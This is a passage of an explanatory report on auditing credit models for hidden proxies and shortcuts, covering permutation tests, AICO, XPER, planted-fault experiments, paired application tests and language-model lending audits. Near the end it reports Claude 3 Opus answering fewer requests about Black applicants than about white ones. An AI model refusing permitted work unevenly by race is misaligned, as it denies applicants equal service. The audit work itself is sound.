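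As the number of copies grows, each copy's shuffling score falls faster than its weight. With ten copies, each has a tenth of the original weight, but shuffling one adds only 0.02 to the error, a hundredth of the original increase.

### What this does to a search for proxies

Credit data rarely contain exact copies of a feature but contain many near copies, especially of features that might be proxies. A model might use an applicant's postcode, nearest branch and telephone area code, all of which describe where the applicant lives. Each may have a low permutation score, and removing any one of them may barely reduce the model's performance. A reviewer who tests them one at a time could conclude that location hardly matters, even if the model's decisions depend heavily on it. Removal with retraining is the more misleading of the two methods here, because the new model can recover the missing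 information from the remaining features.

The remedy is to shuffle related features as a group, keeping each person's values together. This works only if the reviewer knows which features belong in the group.

A high score does not show that a feature is a proxy either. In the invented town, where postcode predicts default only through race, a model that uses postcode alone has an AUC of 0.553. Shuffling postcode across the town lowers the AUC to 0.5, but shuffling a sound feature would produce the same kind of drop.

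If the reviewer knows each borrower's race, they can separate the two cases with a form of conditional permutation, shuffling postcode only within each racial group. The AUC then stays at 0.553 on average, because postcode has no link with default inside either group. Shuffling a sound feature such as utilisation the same way would lower the AUC. The result is harder to interpret for a model with many features, because shuffling within racial groups still breaks postcode's links with income and the other features.

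### Impossible applicants

Shuffling can create applicants who could not exist. Suppose a model uses card balance and credit limit as features. A shuffle might give a balance of £9,000 to someone with a limit of £500. The training data contain nobody like this, so the model's prediction may be absurd. Part of the increase in error therefore comes from cases the lender will never see. Borgonovo and colleagues mention other examples from earlier work, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

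They use the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 records of house values with 13 features, to show how large the distortion can be. In one of their models, a linear regression with terms for every pair of features, shuffling ZN (the share of land zoned for large plots) raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so with ZN shuffled the model was much worse than guessing the average value. When they restricted the shuffle to plausible values, the error rose by 0.72.

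SHAP values can go wrong in the same way, because the general method of calculating them also mixes one case's features with another's. One record had a house value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, but its property-tax feature received a SHAP value of 448. The calculation had relied on predictions for impossible houses, including a prediction of −1,000.

Their random forest was much less affected on these data. A tree can only put an impossible case into one of its existing groups, so its predictions stay within the range of outcomes in its training data. The same mechanism should give some protection to the boosted trees that many lenders use. However, the random forest did worst in one of their simulations, so the protection is not complete.

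That simulation had ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two of them had coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The correct importance for each of these two was 0.033 when the shuffle preserved their correlation. With an ordinary shuffle, a linear regression and a neural network both gave scores close to 0.167, the value for uncorrelated features, and a random forest gave higher scores.

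Borgonovo and colleagues count all of these scores as too high, but that is debatable for the linear regression. Its coefficient on each of these features is about 1, so the 2b² rule, multiplied by the feature's variance of 1/12, gives exactly 0.167. The ordinary shuffle correctly measured how much the finished model uses the feature. The 0.033 figure measures what the feature contributes that its near copy cannot, and by that measure the feature ranks below another with half its coefficient. Someone looking for overlapping proxies would usually want the 0.167 figure. The random forest's extra importance cannot be justified this way, because it comes from predictions in regions without data.

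Their preferred way of restricting the shuffle works as follows for card balances:

1. Rank each feature's values and convert the ranks to values from a normal distribution.
2. Predict each borrower's converted balance from the other converted features.
3. Shuffle the errors of these predictions among borrowers and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back into pounds.

Someone with a low limit therefore gets a balance typical of people with low limits, adjusted by another person's deviation. This brought the scores for the linear regression and the neural network close to the correct values in the simulation, while the random forest's scores varied more. Replacing values with knockoffs of the converted features worked about as well in the simulation, but on the housing data it only reduced the score for ZN from 220 to 54.

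The method guarantees realistic data only if the converted features follow a joint normal distribution. Credit files fit this assumption poorly, as they do with knockoffs. The method can also break hard limits. It never produces a balance outside the range of real balances, but it could still give someone with a £500 limit a balance of £520, though this is a much smaller error than a balance of £9,000.

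### AICO, a significance test for finished models

A small increase in error could be due to chance. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) turns baseline replacement into a statistical test that needs no retraining. Horel works at Upstart, the online lender.

For each borrower in a test sample, the tester runs the model twice, once with the feature's real value and once with the baseline value, and scores both predictions against the outcome. When the outcome is whether the borrower defaulted, the score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The feature's effect for that borrower, Δ, is the score with the real value minus the score with the baseline value.

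Suppose the model gives a borrower a 4% default probability with her real utilisation and 6% with average utilisation. If she repays, Δ is ln 0.96 − ln 0.94, or about 0.02, so the real value improved the prediction. If she defaults, Δ is ln 0.04 − ln 0.06, or about −0.41.

The test statistic is the number of borrowers with a positive Δ. If the median Δ is zero, this number behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With 7,500 borrowers and a 1% significance level, the feature is significant if the count is above 3,851. If the count is exactly 3,851, a random draw decides the result, with about a 77% chance of significance, so that the false-positive rate is exactly 1%.

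The error rate holds for any type of model and any sample size, and no other test of the median with the same error rate is more likely to detect a positive median. The method also gives a confidence interval for the median Δ, which serves as the importance score. The test mainly requires the borrowers' effects to be independent of each other. Loans only roughly satisfy this, because a recession affects many borrowers at once. In an application to 117,523 Los Angeles mortgages, Giesecke and colleagues average the effects over each loan's months. This averaging accounts for repeated observations of the same loan, but not for shocks that many loans share.

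They compared AICO with other methods on simulated data with a yes/no outcome, 12 useful features and 7 useless ones. About 10% of cases had the rarer outcome. Two of the rival methods, the conditional permutation test (CPT) and the holdout randomisation test (HRT), replace a feature with values from an estimate of its distribution given the other features. Over ten repetitions, there were 120 opportunities to miss a useful feature and 70 to select a useless one. At the 5% level, the totals were:

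| Method | Useful features missed (of 120) | Useless features selected (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| AICO | 0 | 4 |
| CPT | 0 | 9 |
| HRT | 12 | 13 |
| Removal with retraining (LOCO) | 0 | 33 |
| Knockoffs from a normal distribution | 6 | 11 |
| Knockoffs from a neural network | 2 | 4 |

Removal with retraining selected nearly half of the useless features. A likely reason is that two neural networks trained separately differ slightly by chance, and a test sample of 500,000 cases is large enough to detect such small differences. The method did much better when the outcome was continuous, with 2 false selections out of 70. AICO was also more than a thousand times faster, since it did not require training 19 new networks.

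This was an easier problem than credit scoring, as the model's AUC was above 0.99, compared with about 0.75 for typical default data. AICO also needs large test samples to detect weak features. With 1,000 test cases instead of 500,000, it missed one useful feature in all ten repetitions and another in seven.

The credit application used records of 30,000 Taiwanese cardholders from 2005, with 23 features. The model averaged 100 boosted-tree models and had an AUC of 0.786 on the 7,500 cardholders in the test sample. At the 1% level, nine features were significant:

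| Feature | Median Δ |
|---|---|
| Repayment status, September (most recent) | 0.150 |
| Repayment status, August | 0.121 |
| Repayment status, July | 0.095 |
| Repayment status, June | 0.059 |
| Repayment status, May | 0.037 |
| Repayment status, April | 0.030 |
| Marital status | 0.002 |
| Sex | 0.002 |
| Age | 0.0004 |

The model thus gained a little accuracy from three protected characteristics even though it already had each person's recent payment record. Giesecke and colleagues conclude that a score without these characteristics might be less accurate. The effects are small, at most about a fifteenth as large as the effect of the weakest repayment feature. The model received the characteristics directly, so the test does not show which other features would act as proxies for them if the lender left them out.

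Education, the credit limit, and all the bill and payment amounts were not significant, but the model can still use features that are not significant. It clearly uses the amount paid in September, for example. If it didn't, Δ would be zero for everyone, but the median was −0.012, six times as large in magnitude as the median for marital status.

The baseline probably explains the negative sign. A few people make very large payments, so the mean is higher than what most people pay. Replacing each payment amount with the mean makes most cardholders look safer, and most of them do repay, so most predictions improve. The real payment amounts could still improve the predictions on average, because they may help a great deal with the minority who default.

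The same problem can affect a yes/no flag, for which AICO uses the opposite value as the baseline. Suppose 60% of borrowers have a flag, 8% of them default, compared with 4% of the others, and the model predicts these rates correctly. The real value gives a better prediction than the opposite value only for unflagged borrowers who repay (38.4% of all borrowers) and flagged borrowers who default (4.8%). Together they make up 43.2% of borrowers, so the test finds the flag insignificant. If only 40% of borrowers had the flag, the share would be 60.8% and the flag would easily pass the test, although the model relies on it in the same way.

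A significant AICO result is good evidence that the model uses a feature and gains from it for most borrowers, but an insignificant result is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. To test whether a feature affects decisions at all, the tester can have AICO use a score that depends only on the model's prediction, and look for changes in either direction.

### Dividing a model's accuracy among its features

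Permutation scores do not add up to the model's total accuracy. In the duplicate example, each copy scores 0.5, but shuffling both together gives a score of 2. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (Hué, Hurlin and colleagues, 2022, later published in *Management Science*) addresses this with a method called XPER. Like SHAP, XPER averages each feature's contribution over the orders in which features could be added, but it divides up the model's accuracy instead of a single prediction.

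In the duplicate example, the calculation starts with both copies shuffled and restores their real values one at a time. The table shows how much each step reduces the squared error.

| Order | Credit to first copy | Credit to second copy |
|---|---|---|
| First copy restored first | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second copy restored first | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The two credits add up to 2, the full amount that the model loses without X. This makes near copies of a proxy harder to overlook than they are with permutation importance, although ten copies would each still get only a tenth of the credit.

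XPER works with any measure of performance, including the AUC and a lender's profit. For the AUC, the starting point is 0.5, the value when no feature is related to the outcome. In an illustration by Hué and colleagues, a model with three features has an AUC of 0.78, or 0.50 + 0.14 + 0.10 + 0.04. The first feature accounts for half of the gain over random ranking. The method needs no retraining, but the number of feature combinations grows quickly with the number of features, so Hué and colleagues use an approximation for larger models.

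Comparing each feature's contribution to the AUC in the training and test samples can identify the feature through which a model has fitted noise. In another of their illustrations, the AUC falls from 0.90 in training to 0.78 in the test sample. The second feature's contribution falls from 0.20 to 0.08 while the others stay the same, so all of the overfitting comes from that feature. A lender could make the same comparison between a random test sample and an out-of-time sample to look for a shortcut that has stopped working.

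Comparing a feature's contribution across groups of borrowers is also useful. A model might have an AUC of 0.85 for one group and 0.65 for another because one feature contributes 0.21 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. In the invented town, postcode would contribute 0.053 to the AUC overall and nothing within either racial group.

Hué and colleagues applied XPER to a machine-learning model of default on car loans from an international bank. A small number of features accounted for a surprisingly large part of the AUC. The features that contributed most to accuracy were not always those with the largest SHAP values, which don't depend on whether a prediction is right. A reviewer needs both measures, because a feature that changes many predictions without improving them may cause people to be declined for no good reason.

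They also calculated XPER values for individual borrowers, grouped borrowers with similar values, and trained a separate model for each group. The separate models were more accurate than a single one. A lender would need another way to assign new applicants to groups, because an individual's XPER value depends on whether that person defaulted.

XPER can still produce impossible applicants. To measure what a feature contributes, it combines one borrower's values for some features with other people's values for the rest, so it can pair a £500 limit with a £9,000 balance.

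## Planting a known shortcut to see whether a test finds it

If one of these tests finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be sound or the test may have missed a fault. Suppose a validator, who checks a lender's model independently of those who built it, thinks there is a 50% chance that the model relies on a shortcut. The validator runs a test that never raises a false alarm, and the result is clean. If the test catches 95% of shortcuts, the chance that the model relies on one falls to about 5%. If it catches 20%, the chance falls only to 44%.

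To measure the catch rate, the validator needs a model with a known fault. Planting a shortcut provides one, so the validator knows the correct answer in advance. An early study of credit models, *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (Modarres, Louie and colleagues, 2018), shows the difficulty of working without a planted shortcut. The researchers trained a neural network on applications for home-equity credit lines and compared three methods of explaining its predictions, using the weights of a logistic regression as the correct answer. One method agreed with the regression on all seven of its most important features, another on six, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, on two. The researchers could not tell whether the disagreements came from errors in the explanations or from the network having learned different patterns.

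### The procedure

1. Add a feature to the training data whose values match the outcome much more often than chance. In the data that represent later use, give it values with no link to the outcome.
2. Train one model on these data. Train a second on the same data after shuffling the planted feature, so that both models have the same list of features.
3. Check that the first model uses the planted feature and the second does not.
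4. Run the test on both models. The person reading the results should not know which model is flawed or what the flaw is.
5. Repeat with other planted features. Count the flawed models in which the test finds the flaw (detections) and the clean models in which it reports one (false alarms).

The clean models are necessary because a test that flags every model would have a perfect detection rate. Many models are needed too, because a test that finds the flaw in 20 out of 20 could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%.

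Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, precisely define the kind of feature to plant. They divide a model's inputs into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part gives information about the outcome that the core part lacks, but it no longer does so once the model is in use.

Step 3 checks that the model uses the planted feature. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured reliance by adding the planted signal to cases the model had put in other classes and calculating the share that the model then moved to the class linked with the signal. They called a model flawed if this share was above 85% and clean if it was below 10% for every signal they tested. A lender could take applicants the model approves, switch the planted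 flag on and count how many the model then declines.

### A flag that matches the outcome 95% of the time

Suppose 10% of borrowers default, and the tester adds a flag that is on for 95% of defaulters and off for 95% of the others. Of every 1,000 borrowers, 95 defaulters and 45 non-defaulters have the flag on. The default rate is therefore 95/140, or 68%, when the flag is on and 5/860, or 0.6%, when it is off.

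The flag's AUC in training is 0.95, the same as its match rate. This holds for weaker flags as well:

| Match rate | Default rate, flag on | Default rate, flag off | AUC in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 0.6% | 0.95 |
| 80% | 31% | 2.7% | 0.80 |
| 60% | 14% | 6.9% | 0.60 |

A tester should try flags of several strengths, because a real shortcut is likely to be weaker than the 95% flag. The reliance check needs adjusting for weaker flags. If the flag's errors are unrelated to the other features, switching on the 95% flag multiplies an applicant's odds of default by 361 (19 × 19). With a 10% limit, the model would then decline anyone whose default probability had been above 0.03%. Switching on the 60% flag multiplies the odds by only 2.25, so the model would decline only those who had been above 4.7%. The share of decisions changed by the 60% flag could easily be under 85% even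 though the model uses the flag exactly as it learned to.

Once the model is in use, the flag is random and its AUC is 0.5. A model that uses only the 95% flag still predicts a 68% default probability for every applicant who has it, although only 10% of these applicants will default. The lender would decline all of them, including the 90% who would have repaid.

Permutation importance can miss this fault if the tester uses the wrong sample. On held-back loans from the training period, shuffling the flag lowers the model's AUC from 0.95 to 0.5. On loans from the period of use, the AUC is 0.5 both before and after the shuffle, so the importance score is zero even though the flag determines every decision. Measuring how much the predictions change avoids this problem. If 14% of applicants have the flag, shuffling it changes the value for about 24% of all applicants, and the prediction for each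 of those applicants moves by 67 percentage points.

Fiddler AI, which sells explanation software, planted a similar fault in real loan data. *Debugging Predictions Using Explainable AI* describes deleting every defaulted LendingClub loan from zip codes whose first digit was one of five digits. The zip code's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.78. One would expect a rise of about this size if half of the remaining good borrowers live in the affected areas, because a model can rank all of them as less risky than any defaulter and rank the other half about as well as before. In the example shown, zip code stood out as a large factor in the prediction. But one example from a flawed model, read by someone who knew the flaw, gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

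### Early experiments with images

Much of the early evidence on planted shortcuts comes from image models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in a set of photographs on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. A neural network trained on these pictures could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal present, so it had learned the background.

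They then tried 15 explanation methods that score each part of a picture by its influence on the prediction. They compared each method's scores with the background's own pattern of scores, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. Similarity was between 0.78 and 0.98 for all 15 methods. A stricter comparison, with all the weight on the background and none on the animal, gave 0.44 to 0.70 for most methods but less than 0.08 for two.

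Most of the explanations therefore showed the flaw, but people did not always act on it. In one study, 54 participants acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for sale. With three of the explanation methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a clean model and 2, 2 and 3 for the flawed one. Most participants noticed that the explanation highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, but some recommended the flawed model anyway.

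A second planted fault, wrong labels on 10% of the training pictures, had the opposite result. The explanation for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as it did with the right label. Participants still rejected this model, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added a harder condition, in which the person reading the explanation does not know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Methods that score parts of a picture could highlight the tag when it was present, but did poorly on the blur. They also highlighted the tag when the model did not use it. For the dog photographs, similarity to an ideal explanation that shows only the tag was 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag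 and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that did not. Without this comparison, the first set of scores would have looked like successful detection.

Two hundred people then rated dog-breed models on the same kind of five-point scale. One group received a warning about possible spurious signals and the other did not. The median ratings were:

| Participants saw | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
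|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the picture | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Some explanations made people more doubtful about the flawed model, but only the group that received the warning and saw scores for concepts such as the tag rated it below the midpoint. Someone has to suspect the tag before they can ask for its score, so this result is little evidence that the method would reveal unknown shortcuts.

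A credit model is easier to inspect in one respect. It has named features, so a planted flag would show up in a list of SHAP values. The blurred background is more like a fault inside a legitimate feature, such as incomes that one branch recorded incorrectly, because a list that ranks income first would look normal.

### Faults planted in tables

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted this second kind of fault in US census data used to predict who earned more than $50,000. They replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, and it made the model's predictions jump at age 38.

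Eleven data scientists examined a model trained on this table. Some had charts of SHAP values, and others had an additive model, which adds up one curve per feature so each curve can be viewed separately. Only 4 of the 11 questioned the jump at age 38, although any mention of confusion or suspicion counted. Three noticed that two features held the same information, and one noticed a job category that appeared under three names. The participants' average confidence in understanding the charts was 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that age 38 had the largest effect and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

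Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few explicitly said they were suspicious. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model ready for use.

*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis written at the Dutch bank ING, repeated the experiment with home-equity credit data. For 10% of the good borrowers, Baghele replaced the average age of their credit accounts with the overall mean, 78 months. Nine of ten data scientists noticed the jump at 78, but only one or two noticed each of the other planted data faults, such as duplicate categories. One participant called the jump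 interesting but still rated the explanation 7 out of 7 for being reasonable. However, the average rating for willingness to deploy the model was 2.85 out of 7.

Neither experiment asked people to examine a clean version of the data, so we don't know how often they would have suspected a sound model. The small samples also make it hard to say why 9 of 10 people caught the missing-value fault at ING but only 4 of 11 did in the earlier study.

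### Separating a poor explanation from a missed warning

A person can miss a planted fault because the explanation does not show it or because they overlook what it shows. To distinguish these causes, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, gave the same explanations to people and to a computer program trained to say whether a dataset contained the age-38 fault. If the program can learn to find the fault, the explanations must contain the necessary information.

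They created many datasets, some with the fault and some without, so a false alarm counted as an error. Twenty online workers tried each type of explanation. They practised on 15 examples with feedback and then judged 15 more. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Explanation | Program, 10 records per dataset | Program, 1,000 records | People, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 84% | 100% | 67% |
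| Additive model | 88% | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 57% | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 57% | 67% | 41% |

With 1,000 records, SHAP values and additive models contained all the information needed to find the fault, so people's errors came from misreading them. LIME's output was itself inadequate, since even the program could not reliably find the fault from it, and people using LIME did no better than chance.

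The number of records matters to lenders because a validator may look at SHAP values for only a handful of declined applicants. Ten explanations were not enough for the program to find the fault reliably, let alone a person. The results for people may understate how well validators would do, because the participants were online workers, not specialists. The confidence interval for SHAP was also wide, from about 56% to 79%.

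More recent work has found further causes of both failures. The form of a feature can change its score in an explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which SHAP rates age as important to a 30-year-old's loan decision when it uses exact ages, but less important for the same model when it uses age bands. A developer can also hide a flaw deliberately. In a test reported in *Rule of Thumb* (2026), a model relied on race but included a decoy feature, and SHAP ranked the decoy first in 87% of explanations and race first in 4%. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared explanation methods on artificial tables and on public income and credit data, and found none that was best in every setting. A lender therefore needs to measure the catch rate of the method it uses.

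*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tests for false alarms by reversing the usual design. The study trains a model on ordinary data, then links an irrelevant feature to the outcome in the test data only. The model cannot have learned this link, so an explanation is wrong if it credits the feature because of the link.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed explanations of biased models to 818 non-experts and asked them about loan decisions. Explicitly showing the size of each feature's effect made people slightly better at detecting the bias. Changing the chart so that people noticed less bias also made them trust the model slightly more, even though the model had not changed. A lender that wants to know whether its validators would catch a shortcut should therefore test them with the charts they normally use.

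### Random errors in credit data

Planting a fault also shows whether ordinary accuracy checks would reveal it. Maurino (2025), in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, added errors to the training portion of a public dataset of 32,581 loans and trained ten types of model. The errors affected 30% or 50% of the data and included missing, random and extreme values, duplicate rows and wrong outcomes. Unlike planted shortcuts, the errors in the features were not deliberately linked to default.

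Some errors improved the results. The largest gain was 17% in the F1 score, which combines the share of defaulters that a model catches with the share of its default predictions that are correct. Missing, random and extreme values in each of 14 features, at two levels of error and with ten models, make 840 combinations, so the largest gain will partly reflect luck. Even so, a lender can't assume that bad data will lower a model's F1 score.

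### Looking for shortcuts that nobody planted

Sometimes a tester can reveal a shortcut by changing how the test data are recorded without changing the outcomes. Tanaka and colleagues did this with models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values unevenly doesn't affect their performance, but it changes many of the features the prediction model uses.

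The model's R² was 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 after the stretching, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model restricted to features that the stretching could not affect scored 0.45 on both versions. Tanaka and colleagues also compared models whose features came from the values, from the ranks of the values, or from both. The model with rank-based features scored 0.66 on both versions. That was the lowest of the three scores on the original problems and the highest after the stretching. Someone choosing among the three by their scores on the original problems would have picked a model that relied on the shortcut.

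A lender could apply the same idea to credit data. If a branch recorded some incomes in thousands, the lender could re-enter them in full pounds and rerun the model. The borrowers and their repayments are the same, so any change in the predictions comes from how the incomes were recorded. The lender has to suspect a recording problem before it can run this test.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for possible shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns as yes/no rules that a computer can run, such as whether a sentence contains the word "never". The program keeps the rules that correlate with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier still tends to predict that label when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. Finally, it edits the pattern out of a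 text while preserving the meaning, and measures how the prediction changes.

The last step can show whether the model uses a pattern found in the data. One classifier relied on nine of ten patterns found in a dataset of sentence pairs, and another trained on the same data relied on six of them. In a test on review sentiment, the program found patterns but no evidence that the classifier used any of them.

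For a credit model, the rules could be "income is below 100" or "age is exactly 38", and the edit would replace the suspicious value with a plausible one. A lender could plant such faults and count how often the search finds them. One part of the method would fail on the zip-code fault in the LendingClub data, because the tester had deleted every defaulted loan from the affected areas, which left no cases where the zip code pointed to repayment and the borrower defaulted. The tester would have to skip that check and go straight to changing the zip code on individual applications.

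## Changing one detail of an application and comparing the decisions

In a paired test, the tester submits two applications that differ in one detail, such as the zip code, and compares the decisions. The tester doesn't need training data, repayment records or the model's code, so a journalist or consumer group can try it on any lender that gives quotes online. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method well known with a 2004 study in which they sent employers fictitious job applications under names that suggested different races.

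### The procedure

1. Choose a realistic application and one detail to change.
2. Submit both versions at nearly the same time, with everything else identical.
3. Compare the approval, price or score.
4. Repeat with many different applications.
5. Submit some applications twice without changing anything, to measure how much the results vary anyway.

If the system always gives the same result for the same application, any difference within a pair must come from the changed detail. Cook and Kazinnik (2025) make this point about language models in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, where they ran the models with the randomness switched off. With other systems, the tester needs step 5. If 3% of decisions change when the application stays the same, a detail that also changes 3% of decisions has no visible effect.

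The average gap can be much smaller than the share of pairs that differ, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose changing the name switches 3% of applicants from approved to declined and another 3% from declined to approved. The average gap is zero, but 6% of the decisions depended on the name.

For yes/no decisions, only the pairs with different decisions show whether the changed detail favours one group. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, submitted 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Gemma 3, a language model from Google, and changed only the applicant's name within each pair. The model approved 27.27% of applications with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs. The model approved only the application with the white name in 12 of these and only the one with the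 Black name in 10. If names had no systematic effect, each of the 22 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 would occur 83% of the time. Only a split of 17 to 5 or wider would have been significant at the 5% level.

Comparing prices and scores reveals more than comparing approvals alone. The woman in the first section had a 12% default probability, and the lender's limit was 10%. If a different postcode lowered her probability to 11%, the lender would still decline her, so a test that recorded only approvals would miss the effect.

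### Details that should never matter

An invariance test is a paired test of a detail that should make no difference, such as the application number or the order in which an applicant lists two bank accounts. The correct result is known in advance, so nobody has to decide whether a difference is justified. In the earlier example of a tree that split on the last digit of the application number, a lender could resubmit applications with a different last digit and look for changes in the score. The lender would need to test many applications, because the digit affects only those that reach that node.

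The wording of a free-text field is harder to test, since rewording a text can change its meaning. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested the effect of wording on decisions about complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Two language models were instructed to rewrite each complaint in 36 styles while keeping every fact. The styles were meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Three AI systems then decided whether the complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

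In a final test on 1,000 new complaints, those written in a style that suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status writer got slightly more generous results, but every gap in the rate of monetary remedies was within 0.5 percentage points. Individual decisions varied more, with two versions of the same complaint getting different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Some rewrites changed the facts. Two other language models checked a sample of rewrites and flagged important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, but decisions still varied among the rewrites that neither model flagged.

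Priest also changed facts in the complaints, for example by adding a documented bank error. The systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to these changes as to changes in style, so the small style gaps are not explained by the systems ignoring what they read. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision removed about 90% of one system's education and status gaps, but it did not make individual decisions more stable. The texts were complaints rather than loan applications, but a lender that uses a language model to read applicants' explanations of missed payments could see the same instability.

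### The college test at Upstart

The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) describes a paired test of Upstart, whose model used information about applicants' education. The Center, a US nonprofit, requested quotes for a 24-year-old in New York City with a bachelor's degree in computer science. He earned $50,000 as an analyst, had been in his job for five months, had $5,000 in savings and wanted $30,000 to refinance his student loans. The Center changed only his college. These are the quotes for a five-year loan:

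| College | Annual rate, including the fee | Upfront fee | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University (NYU) | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,287 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

Howard is a historically Black university, and New Mexico State has a large share of Hispanic students. The Center put the extra cost at $3,499 for the Howard graduate and $1,724 for the New Mexico State graduate. The fee comes out of the $30,000, so the Howard graduate would also receive $729 less than the NYU graduate. With a three-year loan, the Howard graduate would repay only $583 more.

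According to WSHU's *Graduates Of Historically Black Colleges May Be Paying More For Loans* (2020), the Center made dozens of loan applications that listed many different colleges. The Center published quotes for three colleges and said the others followed the same pattern.

According to Bloomberg's *Lender Disputes Accusations of Discrimination Based on College*, Upstart objected that one person had applied 26 times over two and a half months, during which both the person's creditworthiness and Upstart's model had changed materially. The objection is serious because quotes from different months may differ for reasons other than the college. The Center could have addressed it by requesting the NYU and Howard quotes on the same day and repeating the NYU request at the end. The published quotes have no dates, so it is hard to tell how much of the $3,499 was due to the college.

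Upstart later confirmed that the college mattered. When five US senators wrote to the company after the test, it said the main education criterion in its model was the average test score of a college's incoming students. The model grouped colleges by this score. Welbeck and Kaufman (2020), who worked at the Center, recreated the groups from public data and found that Howard had been the only historically Black college in the top half. A test with another historically Black college might have produced a larger gap.

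In its other replies, Upstart answered a different question. Its chief executive, Dave Girouard, called the applicants "hypothetical, contrived", and its co-founder Paul Gu wrote in *Upstart’s Commitment to Fair Lending* that quarterly tests on millions of real applicants showed that education and employment data reduced bias. Upstart had also told the CFPB that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average rates 16% lower. These figures compare Upstart's model with a traditional one, whereas the paired test compares two applicants scored by the same model. Upstart could well have offered Howard graduates cheaper loans than a traditional lender would while still charging them more than NYU graduates with the same finances.

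Upstart then stopped using test scores. Relman Colfax, which later monitored the company, explains that Upstart began grouping colleges by their graduates' median income, adjusted so that minority-serving colleges had the same average as the rest.

The Center also compared two Wells Fargo student loans and found that a community-college student would pay $1,134 more on a $10,000 loan than a student at a four-year college. This was not a true paired test, because the Center used the averages of advertised rate ranges and the community-college loan ran for 12 years instead of 15.

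### Audits of language models with race stated

Much of the recent evidence from paired tests in lending comes from language models, which produce text in response to written instructions. Lenders do not normally let these models make loan decisions on their own, and Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually predict default less well than established models. But lenders may use them to read documents or answer customers, and researchers can send them thousands of applications.

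For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025, first released in May 2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, one for every combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each of the 6,000 applications and what interest rate to offer. In other experiments, they suggested race through a name or city, or added an instruction.

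| Signal of race | Added instruction | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | None | 8.5 | 35 |
| Stated | Use no bias | None detected | 14 |
| Stated | Comply with fair-lending law | About 2.5 | About 25 |
| Name | None | 1.3 | 10 |
| City | None | Not significant | 6 |

All the gaps disadvantaged Black applicants. When the application stated race, being Black had about the same effect on approval as a credit score 120 points lower, and on the interest rate as a score 30 points lower. The gaps were larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 47 basis points, which would add about $35,700 in interest to an average mortgage over 30 years.

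Bowen and colleagues repeated the main test on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but not all showed a gap in approvals. Meta's smaller model approved everyone, so it had no approval gap. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. A tester who drops unanswered requests would miss this difference in treatment.

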